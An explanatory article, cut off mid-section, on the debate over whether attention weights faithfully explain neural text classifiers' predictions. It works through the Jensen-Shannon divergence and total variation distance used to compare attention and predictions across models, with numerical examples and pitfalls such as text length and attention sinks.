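# Do attention weights explain a model's predictions? The debate, and how Jensen-Shannon divergence is used to compare models

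## What attention weights are, and the claim that they explain

Attention is a component of neural networks, the trained mathematical models behind machine translation, text classification and chatbots. A network that reads a text turns each word into a list of numbers and later has to combine those lists into one. An attention mechanism does this by taking a weighted average. The weights in that average are the attention weights. They are non-negative and sum to 1, and the network computes new ones for each text.

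By 2014, researchers were printing these weights next to the words they belong to. Many came to read a large weight as a reason for the prediction, for example that the model rated a film review negative *because of* the word "waste". Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation* and concluded that it mostly fails. Others disagreed, and by 2022 Bibal, Cardon and colleagues listed nearly thirty works that bear on the argument in *Is Attention Explanation?*.

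### From words to a prediction

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with text classifiers, such as a model that reads a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive.

An encoder first turns the words into hidden states, one vector (a list of *m* numbers) per word. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text once from left to right and once from right to left, carrying a memory of earlier steps. Because of that memory, the hidden state at "waste" also contains some information about the words before and after it, which is the source of much of the later dispute.

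Next, a scoring function compares each hidden state hₜ with a query vector Q and returns a score eₜ. In question answering, Q encodes the question. A classifier with no second text to compare against can use a vector learned in training instead. Two scoring functions are common:

- additive attention: eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)
- scaled dot-product attention: eₜ = (hₜ · Q) / √m

The additive form comes from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014). It is a small neural network in which training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The dot-product form, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √m. The division keeps the scores small. If the entries are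 independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the raw dot product has variance *m*, so with 64 entries its standard deviation is 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores that large would push the next step into a region where training has almost no gradient to use. Jain and Wallace got broadly similar results with both functions, so the choice between them matters little to the dispute.

That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into weights:

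αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ)

The exponential makes every score positive, so no word gets a weight of exactly zero, however irrelevant it is. The division makes the weights sum to 1.

Finally, the model averages the hidden states using these weights, c = Σₜ αₜhₜ, and passes the average to an output layer, ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ is another learned vector and σ converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts all of these parts together to make the predictions accurate, but it does not reward weights for being informative to a reader.

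Suppose the review is "a dull film", each hidden state has four entries, Q is (1, 1, 1, 1) and θ is (0, −2, 1, 0). The numbers are invented, and real hidden states are much longer.

| Word | Hidden state h | h · Q | Score e | exp(e) | Weight α | θ · h | α × (θ · h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 4 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 | −6 | −3.77 |
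| film | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 | −1 | −0.23 |

The exponentials sum to 11.76, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The weighted average is (0.77, 2.12, 0.23, 0). The output layer turns this into −4.00, and σ turns that into 0.018, so the predicted probability that the review is positive is just under 2%. As one would hope, "dull" has the largest weight and also accounts for nearly all of the prediction.

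The row for "a" fits the claim that attention weights explain predictions less well, because the word gets 14% of the attention but adds nothing to the total. Its hidden state has only one nonzero entry, and the output layer multiplies that entry by zero. A word's contribution is its attention weight times the value the output layer computes from its hidden state, and the weight carries no information about that value.

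### One attention layer, or dozens of heads

The classifier above has a single attention layer, whose weights feed directly into the last step. This makes it close to the most favorable case for interpreting attention weights as reasons for a model's predictions.

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Unlike the BiLSTM classifier, it has no recurrent network. It uses self-attention, in which each position in the text has its own query and takes a weighted average over the positions of the same text. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own learned projections of the vectors, and the layers are stacked. The encoder of the original transformer has six layers of eight heads. For a three-word review, each head produces nine weights, so the encoder produces 432, while the BiLSTM classifier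 produces three. Anyone who wants to explain a prediction with these weights first has to decide which ones to look at or how to combine them.

When attention layers are stacked, each layer after the first averages vectors that already mix information from the whole text. Each layer also adds its input to its output through a residual connection, so some information bypasses the attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues still listed interpretability as a possible side benefit of their design, pointing to heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

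### How the weights became heatmaps

The practice of interpreting attention weights began in machine translation. Earlier neural translators squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector, and their quality fell steeply on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues had the model compute a new weighted average of the English hidden states for each French word it produced. They plotted the weights as a greyscale grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. Most of the bright cells lie on the diagonal, but they run in reverse where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", because French puts these adjectives after the noun. They took the grid to show which source positions counted for more in producing each word. They also stated that every hidden state contains information about the whole sentence, with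 a focus on nearby words. A bright cell at "Area" therefore marks a large weight on the hidden state at that position, which is not quite the same as a large weight on the word itself.

Any bilingual reader can check a translation model's grid of attention weights, because people know which French word translates which English one. Later uses of attention lacked this advantage, because nobody has a comparable answer key for, say, why a network judged a review negative.

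Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) soon applied attention to image captioning. Their model, presented in *Show, Attend and Tell*, describes a photograph one word at a time, with weights over a 14 by 14 grid of image regions at each word. They enlarged and blurred the weights and laid them over the photograph, so that the regions with the most weight appeared brightest. They wrote that these pictures added "an extra layer of interpretability", and used them to get an intuition for the model's mistakes, such as the caption "A woman holding a clock in her hand." They also observed that neighbouring regions draw on heavily overlapping parts of the image. A region's features therefore include information about its neighbours, as a word's hidden state does.

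The most careful of these early designs comes from medicine, where more was at stake in getting the reasons right. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the visit histories of patients of Sutter Health, an American hospital network. They warned that the recurrence in a standard attention model's hidden states hinders interpretation. RETAIN therefore uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights, and the vectors it averages are linear encodings of single visits, with nothing from other visits mixed in. The largest weights identify the visits that matter. For the diagnoses and drugs within a visit, Choi and colleagues multiplied the weight by the item's encoding and by the output layer, rather than relying on the weight alone, much as in the last column of the table above. In their example patient, old skin complaints contributed almost nothing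 to the prediction and recent heart problems contributed a lot. RETAIN was almost exactly as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network, with an area under the ROC curve (a standard score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.8705 against 0.8706.

Most later work used the heatmap without the precautions. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues for the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They admit in a footnote that one of them had made a similar claim. The view persisted after their paper. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight a direct indication of how important its feature vector is relative to the others. Taken strictly, that is a claim about vectors, but they also say that the weights can deepen one's understanding of how inputs relate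 to outputs.

### What "explain" can mean

People who argue about heatmaps often want different things from them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A heatmap can easily have one property without the other.

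Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon work better with these heatmaps than without them because highlighted punctuation signals an error, even though nothing highlighted had any bearing on the predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that human ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, since a rater who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They worry most about cases such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of it.

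An evaluation from before the dispute shows how easily plausibility and faithfulness are confused. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained a network to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries, with a separate attention distribution for each code. For 100 predicted codes, they took the four-word phrase with the highest weight, added five words on either side, and asked a physician whether the snippet adequately explained the code. He rated 46 snippets informative, including 22 highly informative. A simple search for the phrase most similar to the code's official description did about as well, with 48 informative snippets, including 20 highly informative, although the comparison favored the search by leaving out cases in which it found no match. The search doesn't use the network at all,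 so its snippets can't be faithful to the network. The physician's ratings therefore didn't measure faithfulness, though the snippets may still be what a hospital coder needs.

Explanations also differ in scope. Bibal and colleagues call an explanation local if it accounts for one decision, such as the classification of one review, and global if it describes how the model behaves as a whole. The finding that certain transformer heads regularly link verbs to their direct objects is global. It can be correct without explaining why the model classified a particular review as it did. The dispute is mostly about local explanations.

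### Two other ways to score a word

To test whether attention weights are faithful, researchers need something to compare them with. Jain and Wallace used two measures of feature importance, which is how much an input word affects the output.

Leave-one-out importance, the simpler of them, measures how far the output moves when the model is run again without a given word. In the example, deleting "dull" raises the probability of a positive review from 0.018 to 0.35, while deleting "film" or "a" shifts it by only about 0.01. Both this measure and the attention weights rank "dull" first, then "film", then "a". The calculation assumes that the remaining hidden states stay the same, but in a BiLSTM they would change, because each one contains some information about the deleted word.

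Gradient importance scores a word without deleting it. The gradient measures how fast the output changes for a tiny change in the input, and a word's score is the absolute value of the gradient at its position. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing it, so it captures only the word's effect through the hidden states. If each hidden state depends only on its own word, the word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient, so the two scores should tend to agree. In a BiLSTM, changing one word alters every hidden state, so the gradient for "dull" also includes effects scaled by the attention weights on "a" and "film". The two scores may therefore disagree, and only an experiment can show how closely they agree in trained models.

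Neither measure is a definitive account of how the model works. Jain and Wallace call both insufficient for interpreting a neural network, and defend them only by saying that everyone knows what each one measures.

The question is whether, for a given text and prediction, a high attention weight on a word means that the word led the model to its output. The arithmetic alone guarantees only that the hidden state at that word's position had a large weight in an average. To conclude that the word led to the output, we must also assume that the hidden state mainly represents its own word and that the output layer uses what the hidden state contains.

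Jain and Wallace argue that attention weights in standard recurrent models largely fail to explain predictions, because they agree poorly with other measures of importance and because very different weights can yield the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe, who had worked on the medical coding model, and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that those experiments do not rule out attention as an explanation. They argued that a model may have more than one explanation, and that weights altered after training no longer belong to a trained model. Other researchers hold that the answer depends on the task, who needs the explanation, and what they need it for.

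## How Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation distance compare two models

Testing the claim that very different attention weights can yield the same prediction requires measuring how much the weights differ and how much the predictions differ. Jain and Wallace used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for the weights and the total variation distance (TVD) for the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used the same measures in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, combined them into a single score for how faithful a model's attention is.

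### From Kullback-Leibler to Jensen-Shannon

JSD builds on an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). For two distributions p and q over the same words,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights for each word, then averages the logarithms using the weights in p. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

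KL is awkward for comparing attention because the order of the two distributions matters. If one model reads the review "awful slow film" with attention weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another gives each word exactly one third, KL is 0.297 from the first model to the second and 0.324 in the other direction. Usually there is no reason to prefer either direction. KL also has no upper limit. Corander, Remes and Koski (2021) point out in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* that KL from p to q is infinite whenever q gives zero weight to something that p does not. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but computers round very small weights down to zero. To keep the result finite, Amini and Kosseim add 10⁻¹⁰ to each weight before taking the logarithm.

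JSD avoids both problems by measuring how far each distribution is from the midpoint between them, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Swapping p and q does not change the divergence, and no term is infinite because m is positive wherever p or q is. Here is the calculation for model A, with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and model B, with weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

| Word | A (p) | B (q) | Midpoint m | p ln(p/m) | q ln(q/m) | Absolute difference |
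|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.392 | −0.139 | 0.6 |
| slow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.139 | 0.392 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 1.2 |

Both KL values are 0.253, so JSD is 0.253 nats, or 0.365 bits.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between models A and B, draws a word at random according to the chosen model's attention weights, and tells you only the word. JSD is the average amount of information that the word gives you about the coin toss. Here it is 0.365 bits, out of a maximum of one bit, which is all the information in a coin toss.

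### Total variation distance

TVD skips the logarithms:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

TVD is the share of the total weight that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The formula halves the sum of absolute differences because the sum includes any moved weight twice, once at the word it leaves and once at the word it reaches. In the table, the absolute differences add up to 1.2, so TVD is 0.6. This means 60% of the total weight has to move from "awful" to "film" to turn A into B. Corander and colleagues show that the best possible guesser in the guessing game is wrong with probability (1 − TVD)/2, which is 20% here.

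When comparing predictions, each distribution gives the probabilities of the possible answers. If one model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive and 0.10 of being negative, and another gives 0.88 and 0.12, the TVD is ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02.

Many two-class models output only the probability of the positive class. If the TVD formula sums over that single output, a change of 0.02 in the probability gives ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, and the scale runs from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1. Amini and Kosseim compute TVD this way and divide by 0.5 to correct for it. They took their metric code from Wiegreffe and Pinter, so other TVD values in the dispute may also be halved. A threshold of 0.01 allows the probability to change by one percentage point on the full scale and by two on the halved scale.

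The number of possible answers also affects TVD. If the probabilities of 100 answers each change by 0.001, TVD is 0.05. Jain and Wallace therefore treated two predictions as equivalent if their TVD was at most 0.01 in text classification, or at most 0.05 in question answering.

### The ceiling, the bounds and the square root

JSD is at most ln 2, or about 0.693. The midpoint m is the average of p and q, so m is at least p/2 at every word and the ratio p/m is at most 2. Each logarithm in KL(p ‖ m) is then at most ln 2, and so is their weighted average. The same bound holds for KL(q ‖ m), and therefore for JSD, which is the average of the two. JSD reaches this maximum when no word has nonzero probability in both distributions, because p/m is then exactly 2 wherever p is nonzero, and likewise for q. Jain and Wallace note that the maximum is the same for texts of any length.

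TVD and JSD also constrain each other:

TVD²/2 ≤ JSD ≤ TVD · ln 2

Corander and colleagues derive both bounds, with different constants because their variation distance omits the factor ½. The lower bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2·TVD². Each distribution is half as far from the midpoint as from the other distribution, so each of the two KL terms that JSD averages is at least 2·(TVD/2)², or TVD²/2. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) credits the upper bound to Lin, who proved it in 1991. JSD equals the upper bound when every word either has the same probability in both distributions or has zero probability in one of them, as with (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6).

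For a TVD of 0.6, the bounds on JSD are 0.18 and 0.416. The pair in the table has a JSD of 0.253, the pair just mentioned has 0.416, and a two-word text with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) has 0.193. So one pair can have more than twice the JSD of another with the same TVD.

It is easy to underestimate the difference a small JSD represents, because JSD grows roughly with the square of the difference when two distributions are close. With weights of (0.43, 0.2, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.2, 0.43), TVD is a tenth of its value in the table, but JSD falls to 0.002, less than a hundredth of its value there. The lower bound allows up to 14% of the attention to have moved when JSD is only 0.01.

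The upper bound can be used to check published figures. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that people and language models gave to political speech, and reports a TVD of 0.75 and a JSD of 0.69 for a randomized baseline. A TVD of 0.75 limits JSD to 0.52 nats, so the paper's JSD figures are presumably in bits, on a scale that goes up to 1. In nats, a JSD of 0.69 would mean total disagreement.

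Some analyses need a metric, which is a distance that is symmetric, is zero only for identical objects, and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from P to R through Q is never shorter than going directly. JSD fails the last condition. Between (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 0.693, but the two legs of a detour through (0.5, 0.5) are 0.216 each, which adds up to only 0.432. The square root of JSD satisfies the inequality; in this example, the direct route has length 0.833 and the detour 0.929. This holds for all distributions because each one can be assigned a point in a Euclidean space with infinitely many dimensions, such that the JSD between two distributions is the squared straight-line distance between their points. The square root is therefore the better choice for clustering models or drawing them on a map. Some software returns the square root under the name "Jensen-Shannon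 distance", so this also needs checking before comparing numbers from different papers.

### Why attention gets one measure and predictions the other

Jain and Wallace give no argument for using JSD on attention and TVD on predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say only that they apply the same metrics. The choice is sensible. TVD on a prediction is in units of probability, so a reader can judge whether a threshold of 0.01 is strict. JSD is more sensitive to words that one model gives almost no weight. If a word's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1, it adds 0.0495 to TVD, the same as a word whose weight rises from 0.4 to 0.499, but it adds about twelve times as much to JSD. That suits a comparison of heatmaps, where a word that was barely highlighted and becomes visible is more striking than one that gets slightly brighter. JSD is also smooth wherever the weights are positive, which helps in a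 computer search for attention weights far from the original ones, like the search Jain and Wallace ran.

Still, this is a convention, and researchers outside the dispute often depart from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) applies JSD to predictions. It replaces the activity of attention heads in a language model and measures how close the resulting probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) are to those from an undisturbed run with step-by-step reasoning. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) uses JSD to compare the outputs of image classifiers that range from one with no attention to an ordinary vision transformer. Images with a high JSD between those two extremes are the ones on which attention changes the classification most, and the study uses them to examine individual heads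 more closely.

For more than two models, JSD is the average KL divergence of each model's prediction from the mean of all the predictions. *DISCO* (2025) uses this to shorten benchmarks. It picks the questions on which many models' predictions diverge most and estimates a new model's score from those questions alone. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, its ranking of models had a correlation of 98.7% with the true ranking, compared with 91.6% when models were scored on randomly chosen questions. DISCO also replaces plain scoring with a trained predictor, so the gain is not due to JSD alone.

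### Comparing two models step by step

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same texts, split into the same tokens. For each text, they compute the JSD between the two attention distributions and the TVD between the two predictions, then report the average and spread of each over all texts. A high average JSD with a low average TVD means the models make similar predictions with different attention.

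This comparison is simple for the BiLSTM classifiers in the dispute, because each produces one attention distribution per text. A transformer produces many, so one has to decide which to pair up. If one model is a later version of the other, for example after further training, the natural choice is to compare each head with the head that has the same layer and number. This makes little sense for two models that started from different random initializations, because the heads within a layer have no inherent order, and head 3 in one model may have the same function as head 7 in the other. One can instead pair each head with its closest counterpart, but this makes the models look more alike than a fixed pairing would.

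In left-to-right language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its JSD is always 0, and the next few have little room to differ. Including these tokens lowers the average JSD, especially for short texts.

Averaging attention over texts or heads before comparing two models can hide differences between them. Suppose that model A puts all its attention on the first word of one text and on the second word of another, while model B does the reverse. The JSD is 0.693 on both texts, but averaging each model's attention over the two texts first gives both models (0.5, 0.5) and a JSD of 0. The spread of the JSD across texts is also needed, because an average of 0.3 could mean that all texts are near 0.3, or that half are near 0 and half near 0.6.

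Finally, interpreting these numbers requires a baseline, because two models with the same design and training data still differ if training starts from different random numbers (the random seed). Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in the seed. Attention was fairly stable on SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. On hospital notes about patients without diabetes, the seed alone changed attention a lot, so a large JSD there is weak evidence that the models differ in any other way. They also trained a model just to copy another's predictions, with no reward for attending to different words. Its average JSD from the original was 0.043 on full-length IMDb film reviews and 0.098 on the diabetes notes, so a JSD of 0.05 between two models would be unremarkable on either data set.

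The German parliamentary study uses the disagreement between human annotators as its baseline. Two groups of annotators had a JSD of 0.35 from each other, and the combined labels of several language models had a JSD of 0.39 from the human labels, so the models matched the humans almost as closely as the two human groups matched each other.

### Where the numbers mislead

**Length.** Any two distributions have a JSD of at most 0.693, but from a *given* distribution the ceiling may be out of reach. JSD is convex: if one moves along a straight line between two distributions, the JSD from a fixed third one never rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends. Its maximum must therefore lie at a corner, where a single token has all the weight. The farthest corner is the token that had the least weight to begin with. If that weight is a, the largest possible JSD is

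ln 2 − ½[(1 + a) ln(1 + a) − a ln a]

The largest possible JSD from attention spread evenly over 179 tokens, the average length of an IMDb review in Jain and Wallace's data, is 0.676. For 19 tokens, the average for SST, it is 0.589. The same JSD is closer to the maximum on a short text than on a long one. When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed a model's attention as far from the original as they could, the average JSD reached 0.69 on three data sets but never exceeded 0.653 on SST. Amini and Kosseim got 0.691 on IMDb and 0.626 on SST with a similar method. The SST figures can exceed 0.589 because trained attention is uneven, so the least-attended token usually has less than 1/19 of the weight. Short sentences probably explain part of the gap between SST and the other data sets. Dividing each JSD by the largest value possible for that text makes short and long texts easier to compare.

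JSD and TVD depend only on the numbers they compare, not on what the words or labels mean. Suppose that a review contains "awful", "terrible" and "the", and that "terrible" and "the" have equal attention weights. Moving 0.3 of the weight from "awful" to "terrible" gives the same JSD as moving it to "the", though most readers would say that the first change leaves the explanation intact. Similarly, TVD is the same when the predicted probability that a review is positive falls from 0.51 to 0.49 as when it falls from 0.90 to 0.88, though only the first change switches the prediction from positive to negative.

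Sparse attention saves computation by dropping some tokens and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) proves that the JSD between the full and sparse weights depends only on the total weight of the dropped tokens. The formula above gives this JSD if a now stands for the total weight of the remaining tokens before rescaling. Dropping 10% of the weight always gives a JSD of 0.036, whether the dropped tokens are filler or include the name that answers the question.

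Many transformers put most of their attention on an attention sink, a position (often the first token) that draws attention regardless of its content. Suppose two models each put 0.9 of their attention on the same sink and divide the remaining 0.1 among entirely different words. Their JSD is 0.1 × 0.693, or 0.069, which looks like close agreement. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights raises JSD to 0.693, its maximum. Now suppose two other models divide their attention among the words in the same proportions, but one puts 0.9 on the sink and the other puts 0.5. Their JSD is 0.102 with the sink, so they seem less alike than the first pair, but it is 0 without the sink.

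Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, measured how often such reversals happen. In ten pretrained models from five families, they asked which of two heads is more similar to a given one. Between 17% and 47% of the answers changed depending on whether they kept or removed the sink, a choice that papers rarely report. Entropy, a common measure of how evenly attention is spread, has the same weakness. A fall in entropy during training doesn't necessarily mean that attention has become more selective, since in a model with one billion parameters, 95% of the fall came from the growth of the sink. Heads can be chosen for removal by the size of the sink or by how attention is divided among the other tokens. Using the wrong quantity could make a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, more than a hundred times worse.

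Both ways of computing JSD are valid. Leaving out the sink better addresses which words a model relied on, but it can magnify differences in a small share of attention that hardly affects the output. It is safest to report both values, along with the weight on the sink.

Language models often split words into tokens differently, and JSD is only defined when both distributions cover the same units. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to convert attention between tokens into attention between words. The paper uses it to compare attention with grammatical annotations, but it also works for comparing two models. If a word consists of several tokens, one adds up the attention its tokens receive and averages the attention they give, so the weights from each word still sum to 1. This affected about 8% of words in the paper's data. Merging tokens can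 lower JSD but never raise it, because it removes any difference in which part of a word the two models attend to. Special tokens, such as the separators that some models insert between passages, may have no counterpart in the other model. One then has to drop them and rescale the remaining weights, which brings back the problem with sinks.

### Comparing heads, checkpoints and readers

JSD on attention also has uses that have little to do with explaining predictions. Clark and colleagues studied what BERT, an early transformer language model, had learned about language. They computed the JSD between every pair of its 144 attention heads, summed over the tokens in their data, and plotted the heads on a plane so that similar heads lay close together. The square root of the JSD would have been a more natural input, since they were plotting distances. Heads in the same layer tended to be close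 together. This surprised them, because earlier work had found that training heads to differ improves machine translation. They suggested that BERT may have learned redundant heads because its training randomly switched off some attention weights.

Papamichalis and Ruane report that the most prominent structure in a standard clustering of BERT's heads is an artifact of how one treats the attention sink. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separator tokens. Heads that share this habit have a low JSD however they distribute the remaining attention, so some of the closeness on the map may come from the separators. Special tokens also complicate the comparison in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022), which found that heads differ slightly more from one another on English than on Java code. The paper suggests that this is because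 code is repetitive, but it also found that BERT puts much less attention on special tokens when reading code, which by itself changes how much the heads can differ.

More recent work compares versions of the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) uses KL instead of JSD to compare attention in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, before and after training it to summarize. The largest change was in layer 2, with a KL of 0.024. The KL in that layer between ordinary further training and LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, was 0.014. The study calls the change in layers 2 and 3 significant, but by Pinsker's inequality a KL of 0.024 means that at most about 11% of the attention moved on average. Whether that is a lot depends on how much attention differs between two training runs with different seeds.

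*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) pairs language models with matching models that also process images, and compares their attention on 148 sentences of plain text. It reports JSD without the attention sink at the start of the sentence, on the grounds that attention there can dominate the raw figure without reflecting any relation between words.

The same study also compares models with people. It tests how well a model's attention predicts how often readers' eyes jump back to earlier text, so it doesn't need to turn eye movements into a distribution. Other researchers do compute a divergence. They can divide the time a reader spends on each word by the total reading time, which gives non-negative values that sum to 1, like attention weights. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares models' attention with the eye movements of people reading chatbot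 answers, lists KL among the measures used in earlier studies and describes their findings as varied. A low divergence from human readers would make a heatmap more plausible as an explanation, but not necessarily more faithful.

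## The case that attention is not explanation

Jain and Wallace reason that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word affects the output, and changing the weights should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, they argue, the new weights explain it just as well as the original ones, so the original heatmap can't be called the reason for it.

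Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model's attention highlights "waste", and the predicted probability that the review is positive is 0.01. They then found weights that highlight "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01. In the preprint, they add that the two words cannot both be responsible. In the conference version, they claim only that the original weights are not a unique explanation. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a text can contain several sufficient reasons for one prediction.

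### Agreement with other importance scores

"Attention is not Explanation" reports tests on twelve tasks. Seven are two-way classification problems, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, posts about hockey from posts about baseball (from 20 Newsgroups), or hospital notes with a diabetes diagnosis from notes without one. In four others, the model answers questions about a news article or a short artificial story. In the last, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

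Most of the results concern the BiLSTM encoder, whose hidden states mix information from the whole text. Jain and Wallace also trained models with an averaging encoder, which passes each word's vector separately through one small learned layer, so each hidden state contains no information about neighboring words. These simpler models classified texts about as accurately as the BiLSTM but were much worse at answering questions.

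For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient importance, and computed Kendall's τ between the two rankings. τ is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also computed τ between the attention ranking and a ranking by leave-one-out importance, which they measured as the total variation distance (TVD) between the predictions with and without the word.

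The table gives the average τ for six of the tasks. Where a task has two values, the first is for class 0 (negative reviews, or notes without diabetes) and the second is for class 1.

| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
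| World or business news | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Diabetes notes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank roughly two thirds of word pairs in the same order. On 20 Newsgroups the share is between 54% and 57%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With the averaging encoder it is over 80% on both data sets.

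These figures come from the preprint. In the conference proceedings, Jain and Wallace report 0.44 and 0.43 for IMDb, 0.07 and 0.21 for 20 Newsgroups, and 0.67 and 0.68 for the averaging encoder on IMDb. The accuracy of some question-answering models also differs between the versions, so Jain and Wallace probably retrained at least some of the models. Both sets of numbers support the same conclusion, but anyone quoting a τ from this paper should say which version it comes from.

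The correlation is statistically significant for nearly every IMDb review, but for fewer than half of the 20 Newsgroups posts. Jain and Wallace warn against reading much into these results because significance depends largely on the length of the text. Even a weak correlation is significant in a hospital note of two thousand words, so the size of τ is more informative.

"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that how large τ must be for attention to count as an explanation is subjective, and instead compares τ across pairs of measures. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other better than either agrees with attention. On average, their τ is more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out scores, and about 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and gradients. The task about pairs of sentences is the only one on which leave-one-out scores agree more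 with attention than with gradients.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so in a text full of irrelevant words it can be low because the two rankings order those words differently, even if they agree about the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness. They reply that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, but does not lower it as much. They add that attention agrees much better with both scores when the model uses the averaging encoder.

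The comparison with the averaging encoder is the weaker reply, because in that model the attention weight is built into the gradient. Irrelevant words with tiny weights therefore tend to have tiny gradients too, so the attention and gradient rankings agree even on words that hardly affect the prediction. The BiLSTM lacks this built-in agreement, so noise could still explain part of the gap between the two models.

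Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM is the main cause, because each of its hidden states combines information from several words, while a heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

### Shuffling the weights

The second expectation, that different attention should produce a different prediction, is easiest to test by shuffling the attention weights. For each text, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and randomly reassigned the weights among the words 100 times. They measured the TVD between each new prediction and the original, then took the median.

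The three weights in the invented review "a dull film" (0.14, 0.63 and 0.23) can be arranged in only six ways. If "dull" loses its large weight, the probability of a positive review rises from 0.018 to between 0.12 and 0.25. The median change over all six arrangements is 0.13. A model whose attention matters shows changes like these, but for the real review containing "waste", the median change was 0.006.

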